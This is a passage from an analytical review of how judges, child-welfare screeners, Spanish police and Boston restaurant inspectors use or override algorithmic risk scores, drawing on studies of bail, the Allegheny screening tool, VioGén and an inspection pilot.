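The clearest differences involved information that the tool ignores. Judges in this city usually decide from a written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were harder on people without a telephone number or with an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct well. They were more lenient when the report noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which does predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the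 same score, and their results were particularly poor in those cases.

High-skill judges relied more on other conditions: they were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment or testing and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment keeps some people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. Imai and colleagues made a similar point when they argued for scoring decisions by what each option would achieve. The judges' advantage may therefore come partly from choosing better conditions, a skill the tool lacks.

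Judges also released fewer defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually another judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. The judge's release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and barely changed for white defendants.

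Most of the additional detentions were of people the tool had recommended releasing. If recommendations protect judges from blame, that protection was not enough to reassure them just after a violent crime. The drop was 5.6 points for low-skill judges, and high-skill judges showed none, but this gap could be due to chance because each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points.

### Judges with other aims

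A judge might do badly on this test because it doesn't measure everything the judge is trying to achieve. One judge may care mostly about preventing violence and accept a few more missed hearings, while another may try to keep parents at home or reduce racial disparities. A tool that predicts misconduct doesn't account for these goals, so it would be unfair to call such a judge a poor predictor.

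Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursues other aims is failing at the task the law sets. This answers the legal part of the objection, but judges don't always stick to what the law allows, so the researchers also tested several alternative aims.

The researchers found similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests, or only new violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, in case judges were deliberately favouring one group. At least 74 percent of judges did worse within every group. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so fairness does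 not explain why the others did worse.

These tests provide strong evidence about bail decisions in this city. They can't be applied to Virginia, where judges may lawfully consider punishment and mercy as well as risk when sentencing. Angelova and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to sentencing for this reason.

### Why Dane County came out differently

In the Dane County trial, following the PSA in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made. This need not contradict the result from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies compare judges with different versions of the algorithm.

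Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, and these were stricter than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues always set the algorithm's release rate equal to the judge's. The choice between these methods can reverse the result. In this invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released without cash bail, and the tool ranks people by risk better than the judge does.

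| | Judge | Tool, as strict as its designers chose | Tool, as strict as the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given cash bail | 25 | 36 | 25 |
| Needless cash bail | 18 | 25 | 16 |
| People without cash bail who miss court | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| Total errors | 31 | 34 | 27 |

The tool does worse than the judge at its designers' threshold and better at the judge's. When most people would come to court anyway, a stricter threshold nearly always imposes needless bail on more people than it stops from missing hearings. Matching the rates also removes the need to decide how much each kind of error matters. In the table, with the same number of people on cash bail, the tool makes two fewer errors of each kind than the judge.

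This means that both published results can be right. It does not prove that the PSA ranks defendants better than the Dane County judge did. To test that, researchers would have to recalculate the PSA's recommendations at the judge's bail rate.

Other differences between the studies may also help explain their results. The Dane County judge may have been among the one in ten who can beat an algorithm. The tools differed, because the city had tested its own on local defendants while the PSA is a national instrument. The studies also defined the decision differently. In Dane County, errors were measured by whether the judge imposed cash bail, regardless of whether the person paid it and went home, while in the mid-Atlantic city the measure was whether the person got out of jail.

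The Dane County researchers made fewer assumptions because they did not extrapolate beyond their data. Angelova and colleagues had to extrapolate, but they studied many more judges and held leniency constant. Their study is more informative for a court deciding whether its judges override too often, provided that the court's judges also rotate and the law gives them one main aim.

### Judges who follow release recommendations more often

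*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the US research organisation RAND, evaluates overrides by comparing judges who make many with judges who make few. When the tool recommended release, 15 percent of judges agreed less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent agreed more than 70 percent of the time. The judges who often disagreed tended to count criminal history and the seriousness of the charge against defendants more heavily than the tool did.

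Judges who usually followed the tool's recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did. Yet defendants assigned to the two groups of judges reoffended at the same rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more.

The comparison includes everyone assigned to a judge, released or not, so we don't have to guess what the detained people would have done if released. We would expect the stricter judges' defendants to reoffend less, since people in jail can't commit crimes outside it. They didn't, so either the additional people the lenient judges released were rarely dangerous, or jail made some people more likely to offend later and cancelled out the benefit.

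The comparison depends on the two groups of judges seeing similar defendants. Anwar and colleagues found that the area a judge represents helps predict how often the judge follows the tool, and areas can differ in crime and policing as well as in their judges. The judge's age and previous occupation also helped predict it, but the factors the researchers could observe left half of the variation unexplained.

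## Hotline records of caseworkers' use of a child-welfare score

Allegheny County's child-protection hotline receives nearly 15,000 referrals a year, and the county records each score and what staff then did. For more than two years, a software fault gave screeners wrong scores without their knowing it. The fault offers a rare chance to see whether officials notice when a tool is mistaken, because no researcher could ethically have set up such a test.

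### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every allegation of child abuse, so the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) affects only the other referrals, which are about 85 percent of the total and mostly concern neglect. For these, the screener listens to the caller, looks up the family in the county's records and then runs the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe the process in detail in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects.

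The tool predicts whether a court will order a child removed from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses the family's past referrals, court and jail records, birth records and data from other county services, but not race. It scores every child in the household, and the screener sees only the highest score. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again and displayed whichever of the two scores was higher.

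When the software pre-selects an investigation because of a score of 18 or more, only a supervisor can approve closing the case. The county at first called these investigations "mandatory", which was misleading because supervisors closed about a third of the cases.

Screeners could see the same records before August 2016, but the county gave them little guidance on how to weigh the records and could not check whether they had looked at them. Screeners also learned what happened to the families only in the rare cases when a child died or nearly died. This feedback was one-sided, because a death could show that a call had been wrongly dismissed, but screeners had no comparable way to learn that an investigation had been needless.

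### Staff who saw the wrong score

The problem was in the queries that retrieved a family's history while the screener waited. They sometimes returned zero where the true value was higher, so a family with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and most were too low. The county fixed the problem in February 2019 and let researchers study it.

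In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores shown on screen. The data cover 11,802 referrals that staff were free to dismiss, from January 2015 to December 2017. Chouldechova had earlier published with both of the tool's builders.

Staff investigated 66 percent of the cases that the software flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. The rate for correct flags must therefore be above 66 percent. To reject any flag, right or wrong, staff had to persuade a supervisor.

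Hotline staff did better at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of those whose score was correct or too high. Investigators, who never saw the score, then opened a case for more than half of the first group and about 15 percent of the second. Families who should have had a mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

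The screeners evidently used information other than the displayed score, because they treated families with the same score differently. They had spoken to the caller and could read the correct records in the county's system. Automation bias predicts that they would have followed the score and treated those families alike.

A screener who ignored the score would also have passed this test, but staff were paying attention to it. Among families who would have qualified for a mandatory flag, the investigation rate rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent after it, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent. Staff seem to have given the score some weight without letting it replace what they already knew.

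Another limitation is that the test measures staff against the corrected score, not against the danger to the child. The researchers also calculated the corrected scores later, after some records, such as who was suspected of the maltreatment, had changed. If an investigation added information that raised a family's recalculated score, staff would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

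### Senior and junior screeners

All the staff in the early records had learned to screen calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would be as good at noticing errors. To find out, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, used records from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and 300 after it, with 16 junior screeners, who started after the launch. Another 49 people worked as temporary staff.

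Senior screeners investigated more families at every score. For referrals with similar allegations and families, the study's regression implies that juniors were about 10 percentage points less likely than seniors to investigate at a score of 1 and about 4 points less likely at a score of 20. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for seniors and 1.1 for juniors. Juniors therefore followed the score a little more closely, as we would expect of people who had never worked without it.

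Junior and senior staff were about equally good at catching errors. At the same displayed score, juniors were 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, and seniors were 14 points more likely. Staff as a whole reacted much less to scores that were too high, investigating about 4 points less often. A missing history is probably easier to notice than a high score that little evidence supports, and a screener who doubts a high score may still investigate as a precaution.

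Some of the difference between seniors and juniors may come from the cases they handled. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complicated referrals to experienced staff. Cheng and Chouldechova decline to say which group decided better, because the county has no good record of which children were maltreated.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

About half of the county's referrals involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of its residents are Black. A separate team asked whether following the tool in every case would widen the racial gap in investigations. Their paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared staff decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child the tool rated as high risk.

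The county then told them that their dataset had problems, including errors in children's ID numbers, and sent a corrected version. The table uses the corrected figures from *Extended Analysis*, by Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022).

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
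| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Following the tool alone would have produced a much larger gap, but it would also have meant investigating 58 percent of all children, far more than the workers did. If the county had investigated only the children who qualified for a mandatory flag, about 26 percent of the total, the gap would have been 11.7 points. A rule that matched the workers' investigation rate would fall between these two, so the gap would probably still be well above 7 points.

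Workers may have narrowed the gap by giving less weight to old records. In a GroupLens blog post about the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker dismisses a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation.

Cheng and Chouldechova found that after the county repaired the fault, staff using the tool were still 5.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child with the same score. When Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the allegations, the type of caller, the family's make-up, and the month and supervisor, the difference fell to 0.7 points, which could be chance. The remaining gap therefore does not by itself show that screeners treat race as a sign of danger. This does not rule out bias in who gets reported to the hotline,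 or for what.

### Before and after the tool

No one has proposed letting the AFST decide alone, so a county considering such a tool will want to compare the decisions workers make with it and without it. Allegheny County paid two Stanford researchers, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, to make this comparison for the first version. Their 2019 evaluation tested whether the trend in decisions changed when the tool was introduced, and followed cases for 17 months. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the results suggest that decisions to investigate became more accurate, particularly for white children, but the study was too small to detect many effects reliably.

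Rittenhouse and colleagues used a much longer record of 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral if it involved a Black child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller (standard error 0.7). This change is larger than the one in the table above, partly because the researchers counted referrals instead of children and used a longer period before the tool for comparison.

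Most of the improvement came from referrals with scores of 18 or more, where the gap had been about 9 points and shrank by 6. Across all referrals, the gap dropped sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then widened again, but the reduction lasted among high-scoring referrals. That reduction may have lasted because rejecting the default in Allegheny County always takes a supervisor's approval. In Kentucky, judges could easily set the bail recommendation aside, and the early effect mostly faded.

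The gap in removals from home within three months also fell by 1.7 points, from 3.5 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated this using abuse referrals as a control group, since the county must investigate all of them and the tool could not affect whether it did. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 3.5 points to no reduction.

They also counted two kinds of apparent mistake: referrals that staff dismissed even though the county removed a child from the family within six months, and investigations that confirmed none of the allegations.

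| Per 1,000 referrals | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, then a child removed: white | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| Dismissed, then a child removed: Black | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigated, nothing confirmed: white | 217 | 178 |
| Investigated, nothing confirmed: Black | 248 | 202 |

Both kinds became rarer for both groups. But among the abuse referrals, investigations that confirmed nothing became more common over the same period, so a general change in how investigators worked probably doesn't explain the improvement.

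However, the first kind of mistake fell partly because of how it is defined. The default made staff investigate more high-scoring families, and an investigated family cannot count as a dismissed one. The gain has to be weighed against the increase in investigations of high-scoring families that did not lead to a removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefit was larger, because leaving a child in serious danger does more harm than an unnecessary visit. Many people would agree, but the judgement depends on values as well as data, and two of the three researchers have a professional stake in the tool.

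### A county where only morning teams saw the score

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. Vaithianathan helped build the AFST. As in the Colorado trial, teams of caseworkers met to decide which referrals to investigate. The county launched its tool in December 2021, but a software limitation meant that only the morning teams could see the score. If chance decided whether a referral went to a morning or an afternoon team, comparing the two would be almost as good as a randomised trial.

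The researchers report small effects. Teams with the score were less likely to investigate low-risk families and more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation. The effects faded over time even though staff consulted the score more often. Teams could disregard the score without asking anyone, which again suggests that advice alone influences decisions less than a default does.

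The study has serious problems, though. Morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was the same. More referrals also came from medical staff in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan say in their abstract that they compared how the two groups changed after the launch, but they later concede that unreliable time stamps made this impossible. They are also inconsistent about whether the tool raised or lowered investigations of low-risk families. Their fullest regression suggests a fall of about 9 points for families rated low or medium risk, but it uses only 6,845 of roughly 130,000 records. The fading is plausible given what happened in Kentucky and Virginia, but this working paper cannot establish the size of the initial effect.

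### Removal as a measure of harm

Each of these studies needs a definition of a correct prediction. The AFST predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home, which can happen only after someone has reported the family and the county has investigated. Removal therefore depends on officials' decisions as well as parents' conduct.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 children in each of two neighbourhoods are in the same serious danger. Investigators remove 10 of every 100 children from the first neighbourhood and 15 from the second, because they judge families in the second more harshly. A model trained on these removals will give children in the second neighbourhood higher scores on average, and its predictions will match later removals as long as investigators keep behaving the same way. But the higher scores will be misleading about danger, which is equally common in both neighbourhoods.

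Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study by Baron and colleagues (2026), which found that calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite evidence that some of the racial difference in risk is real. National racial gaps in confirmed abuse resemble the gaps in infant mortality and premature birth, which suggests that poverty and other hardships contribute to all three.

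Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that investigators don't see the score, so the tool is unlikely to have changed how often they remove children wrongly. This is a reasonable defence of comparing removals before and after the launch, but it doesn't help establish whether a family with a score of 18 is in more danger than one with a score of 12.

Selective labels add to the problem, because a dismissed call counts as correct if nobody reports the family again.

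With such a poor measure, small changes in the data can reverse a result. Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children and workers for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They also note that screeners were not trying to predict removal, so their accuracy at predicting it is a poor test of their decisions. Grimon and Mills avoided much of this difficulty in the Colorado trial by measuring harm from hospital records.

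### What critics say the score measures

Critics argue that the AFST measures a family's contact with public services more than the danger to its children. Drug treatment through a public programme may leave a record that the tool can use, while treatment at a private clinic may not. De-Arteaga and colleagues also worry that the tool could penalise people for having asked the government for help. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports a further argument that the child-welfare system already watches some families too closely and makes arbitrary decisions about them, and that these biases carry over into the tool.

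De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether staff were more likely to override a high score when the family lived in a wealthier area, and found no sign of it. This test covers only how staff used the score. If the score overstates the risk to poor families, staff will pass on that error by treating families with the same score alike.

Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, in the county's view, the tool should inform screeners' judgement and never replace it. They add that the score uses only information screeners could already look up. The county also commissioned outside reviews. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), the researchers Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill carried out an ethical analysis before the launch, and an independent evaluation followed.

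This answers the objection that the tool gives screeners new information about families, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about poverty. A screener with only a few minutes might never have read a ten-year-old court record, but the tool uses such records every time. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well old records predict harm, and the county's data can show only how well they predict a child's removal from home. Oregon faced similar concerns about Black families and stopped using its own tool, while Allegheny County has kept the AFST and updated it several times.

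## Records from police and inspectors

Spanish police nearly always accepted their tool's rating in domestic violence cases, while Boston's restaurant inspectors skipped most of the restaurants that only an algorithm had picked. The theory of feedback predicts the reverse. It holds that officials come to rely on advice they can check, so inspectors should follow a good tool more closely than police officers do. An inspector learns the result of a visit the same day, but an officer who protects a victim may wait months to hear whether her partner has attacked her again.

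### How VioGén rates a victim's risk

VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman and marks each of 35 indicators as present or absent, such as whether the man used a weapon, has talked of suicide or shows extreme jealousy. The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present, and the total determines her risk level.

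*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the thresholds for the questionnaire's fourth version, which the ministry has since replaced. The contact rules and case numbers come from El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026).

| Level | Score, fourth version | Police contact with the victim | Active cases, April 2026 |
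|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | up to 9.4 | – | level abolished |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | every 60 days | 86,663 (84.9%) |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | every 30 days, with periodic checks at home or work | 14,404 (14.1%) |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | every 7 days, with frequent random patrols | 1,023 (1.0%) |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | every 72 hours, with a permanent guard | 22 (0.02%) |

The designers set the lowest threshold so that the software would miss few women who faced another attack, even if that meant more false alarms. They also tried to keep the size of each risk group in proportion to the protection police could provide, so a "low" rating depends partly on police staffing. According to ministry figures in a New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), about 14 percent of women rated low risk have reported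 another attack, as have 8 percent of those rated negligible.

An officer who disagrees with a rating can raise it but not lower it. Laura Madrugador, who works in a police domestic violence unit and represents the police union JUPOL, told El Español that officers can raise a rating by only one level, even when their experience suggests greater danger.

### How much the 95 percent figure shows

Officers in Spain leave the VioGén system's rating unchanged about 95 percent of the time. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* both attribute this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave reporters the same figure ten years later, so their figure may describe how officers treated a much older version of the system.

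The ban on lowering ratings also hides some disagreement. If officers think 10 percent of ratings are too high and 5 percent are too low, they can change only the 5 percent. The records will then show 95 percent agreement, although the officers disagree with 15 percent of the ratings.

Officers would often agree with the software even if they ignored it, because one rating covers most cases. If they assigned ratings at random in the April 2026 proportions, they would still match the software about 74 percent of the time. Spanish officers see a rating in every case, unlike the judge in the Dane County trial, so we can't tell how much of the 95 percent agreement comes from relying on the software.

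Officers also influence the rating before they see it, because they decide which indicators to mark. But their control is limited. Madrugador says that officers sometimes expect a severe rating from the answers they enter and get a medium one.

The answers to the questionnaire may be unreliable. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and more than 80 percent described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock just after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. The women came from a survivors' network, so they may not be typical. An officer who accepts a rating based on poor answers will pass on the error.

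### Women killed after a low rating

Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The police wrote in a report that she was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told reporters that the police never interviewed them.

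In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman received a score of negligible risk in a police assessment near Seville. A judge, who was supposed to be a check on that assessment, refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Her family won a verdict against the state in 2020.

Such cases can't show how well the ratings work overall. The Times reporters found the ratings of 98 women who were later killed, and 55 of them, or 56 percent, had been in the two lowest levels. Those levels held 94 percent of active cases in 2015 and 87 percent in 2021, according to figures Eticas collected. If the ratings were unrelated to danger, we would expect about nine in ten of the women killed to come from those levels. On this rough comparison, women with higher ratings were at least five times as likely to be killed.

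The true ratio could be higher or lower. Ratings often fall over time, so comparing a killed woman's first rating with the current ratings of all active cases would make the tool look better than it is. But police protection probably saved some women with high ratings, which makes the tool look worse. The interior ministry objects to any such analysis because some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner.

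Madrid's regional government has drawn a harsher conclusion. Men killed eight women there in 2025, and the four who were in VioGén all had a low rating, according to Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026). A regional minister said that the algorithms "do not work" and asked for an urgent review. If the ratings were worthless and Madrid had the national mix of cases, the chance that all four women had a low rating would be about one in two. If women with higher ratings were five times as likely to die, the chance would be about one in 13. This is some evidence for Madrid's view, but it comes from four deaths in one region in one year.

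### The ministry's defence

The ministry told the reporters it was an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had helped reduce violence against women. Repeat attacks had fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007. But over those years the police also changed how they protect women, and the system now covers many more cases. If more women report violence at an early stage, the share who suffer another attack could fall even if the ratings don't help. Eticas adds that people who helped develop VioGén did most of the research on it.

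Eticas first asked the ministry for information in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit from the inside. The ministry welcomed the idea but never took it up, so Eticas relied on interviews and public records. A group of Spanish researchers cited by Eticas argues that legal and ethical objections rule out a control group. Withholding protection from women at random would be hard to justify, but the Colorado child-protection trial withheld only a score, and the ministry could have introduced each new version of VioGén in some provinces before others.

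The ministry has kept its confidence in the system despite many well-publicised failures. In 2024, after men killed three women within 24 hours, the interior minister said he had "absolute confidence" in it. The ministry plans to revise the questionnaire in 2026 and add indicators such as attempted strangulation and attacks during pregnancy, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026).

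### Why officers rarely raise a rating

Some officers seem to trust VioGén. Francisco Javier Curto, a commander in Seville, told the reporters that it helps his teams set priorities among about 20 new cases a day. Officials said police were sceptical at first but then made it part of their routine.

Workload could also explain why officers agree with the automatic rating, even if they don't trust it. Under the schedule in the table, a woman with a low rating receives about 6 contacts a year, one with a medium rating 12, and one with a high rating 52, as well as the patrols. In some provinces, one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, so raising a rating may create more work than the unit can do. Eticas cites a 2020 study that found officers relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic increased their workload. This is the best evidence for the workload explanation, though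 the pandemic also changed much else about police work.

Fear of blame could lead officers either to raise ratings or to accept them. An officer who worries about leaving a woman unprotected should raise ratings often, since the rules don't let officers lower them. Officers raise at most about one rating in 20, so this worry can't be their main influence. Accepting the rating may instead protect officers from blame, as the bail recommendation seems to have protected judges in Kentucky. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told the reporters that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". In Spain, the evidence for this is mostly opinion like hers.

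Comparing busy police stations with quiet ones would help separate these explanations. If workload matters most, officers in quiet stations should raise the ratings of similar victims more often. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the software's. That would show how often officers disagree with a rating they go on to accept.

Officers also get little feedback on the errors that matter most. The ministry counts 247 women killed among about 814,000 reported victims since 2007, or 0.03 percent. At that rate, an officer who handles 1,000 cases has about a 74 percent chance that none will end in a killing. Repeat attacks are much more common, but one attack on a woman with a low rating doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

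### Boston's restaurant inspectors

Restaurant inspectors get much better feedback, and their errors usually do less harm. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) examines an eight-week pilot in early 2016. An earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), names the city as Boston. Its inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only about 40 percent of them, so their choice of restaurants mattered.

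1. Every two weeks, inspectors ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they meant to visit them.
2. A simple algorithm ranked the same restaurants by their average number of past violations. A more complex one also used data from the review site Yelp.
3. The city mixed the top choices from all three rankings in random order and asked inspectors to work down the list.

Inspectors knew that the city had used data to add restaurants to their lists, but the city did not mention an algorithm. They could still skip any restaurant. The table covers restaurants that only one of the three methods ranked in its top 20. A minor violation counts as 1 point, a critical one as 2 and one that could directly cause food poisoning as 5.

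| Who chose the restaurant | Restaurants | Inspected | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 (58%) | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 28 (29%) | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 29 (27%) | 11.8 |

Inspectors were half as likely to visit places chosen by algorithms as places they chose themselves, although they found about five more violation points at the algorithms' choices. That is equivalent to one additional serious fault, such as poor refrigeration. Nearly every inspector favored their own choices.

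By a rough estimate, inspectors would have found about 10 percent more points if they had made the same 228 visits but treated all three sources alike, and about 40 percent more if they had visited all of the algorithms' choices first. Both estimates assume that the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had picked out the algorithms' highest-ranked restaurants, but they concede that the skipped ones may have been cleaner.

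The points also depend on the inspector. If strict inspectors recorded more violations in the past, an algorithm trained on those records may partly predict how strict the inspector is. Two of the researchers had worked for Yelp as consultants or employees, but this matters less because the algorithm did about as well without Yelp's data.

### Reasons for skipping the algorithms' choices

Inspectors most often said that the list ignored distance. But they often skipped a restaurant the algorithm had chosen and went to one farther away. Glaeser and colleagues also found no clear evidence that inspectors were targeting overdue restaurants, more serious violations or more popular places.

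Inspectors may have followed rules of thumb about which restaurants are dirty. They believed that older businesses, chains, seafood restaurants and cheaper places had more violations. The restaurants they chose had been open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 3.2 for the simple algorithm's choices and 1.7 for the complex one's. The other differences were small. Friendships with owners are an unlikely explanation, because the city moved inspectors to a new area every two years.

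Same-day results did not correct these beliefs, probably because each inspector saw too few of them. The average inspector visited about three restaurants that only an algorithm had chosen. Past inspections had found anywhere from 0 to 60 points, so three visits could not reliably reveal a five-point difference. Tallying results by source might have revealed it, but only after many more visits.

Agreement rates seem to depend heavily on how much effort it takes to disagree, perhaps more than on feedback. A Spanish officer can accept a rating without doing anything, but raising it creates work. A Boston inspector could skip a suggestion without asking anyone, but following it meant giving up a planned visit. In Allegheny County, the tool's effect lasted where rejecting its default required a supervisor's approval. These settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't rule out an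 effect of feedback.

The city tried other ways of targeting inspections for a few years, then returned to its old system, which made no use of predictions.

### Tools that inspectors rarely opened

Glaeser and colleagues also interviewed 29 US inspection departments. Seven had used data-driven algorithms to guide inspections, and all 29 left the final choice of restaurants to the inspectors. The published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), extended the interviews to 55 departments. It concludes that inspectors in the pilot overrode the algorithms partly to serve the organisation's other aims, but that these overrides did not improve outcomes.

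In one department, 39 percent of the 36 inspectors never consulted the tool's recommendations. Only half of those with more than 12 years in the department consulted them, compared with 12 of the 15 who had been there for three to nine years. The figures don't show whether inspectors followed the recommendations, so we can't calculate an override rate.

In the department's own survey, 47 percent of inspectors called the tool useful or extremely useful and only 6 percent said it was not useful, so they do not seem hostile to algorithms. But just four inspectors consulted it every week. Most of the others who used it did so monthly, quarterly or when they moved to a new district.

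## What judges and caseworkers say about the scores

Case records don't show whether a judge rejected a tool's advice or never noticed it. Interviews and observation can, but they cover far fewer people, and people don't always know or admit why they made a decision.

### Judges who did not know where to look

In July 2020, Pennsylvania's criminal courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which adds up points for factors such as age and past convictions to estimate whether a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission about the tool. Only two of the judges said they consulted it regularly, and neither could recall a case where it had affected what they did.

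Judges never see the score. If it is low or high, the form they receive at sentencing reads "Additional Information", to prompt them to order a report on the person's background. Otherwise the form reads "NA". The commission hoped that judges would read these reports and find more people suitable for alternatives to prison.

The plan failed at the first step because none of the judges wanted to change how often they ordered reports. Some ordered one after every trial and others almost never did. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, since in many counties they contain little that a judge can't learn by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. Judges learn very little from the prompt itself, because it is the same for the people least and most likely to reoffend.

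Many judges knew almost nothing about the tool. All but two misunderstood some part of it, and one phoned a supervisor during the interview because they did not believe their county used it. Commission staff said the pandemic had derailed their plans to publicise it.

Pruss argues that the way the courts are organised explains this better than distrust of algorithms does. She points to each county's settled habits about reports, poor communication with judges, and the commission's concessions to its critics. A 2010 law required the commission to produce a tool. From 2017 to 2019 it received more than 100 public statements about its plans, which were overwhelmingly negative and often about racial bias. The commission responded by removing the most controversial features, including the score itself. Distrust therefore still mattered indirectly, because judges might have used the information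 that was removed. A small majority of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and more than half wanted other information at sentencing, such as which sentences reduce reoffending.

Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. She thinks these volunteers knew more about risk tools than most judges. If so, the others probably used the tool even less. Pruss, who has campaigned against such technology, concludes that courts should abolish tools that predict reoffending, but her interviews support a narrower conclusion about one unusually uninformative tool. The commission's own data support her on that point, since judges ordered reports as often after the launch as before.

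### Scores as a public justification

Bail judges usually see a score, and some cite it in open court. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44 percent of those who handled bail hearings in four large urban courts in different parts of the United States. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

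These hearings often last about five minutes. One judge said the score helped most when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file. Another found it useful only when it was very high or very low.

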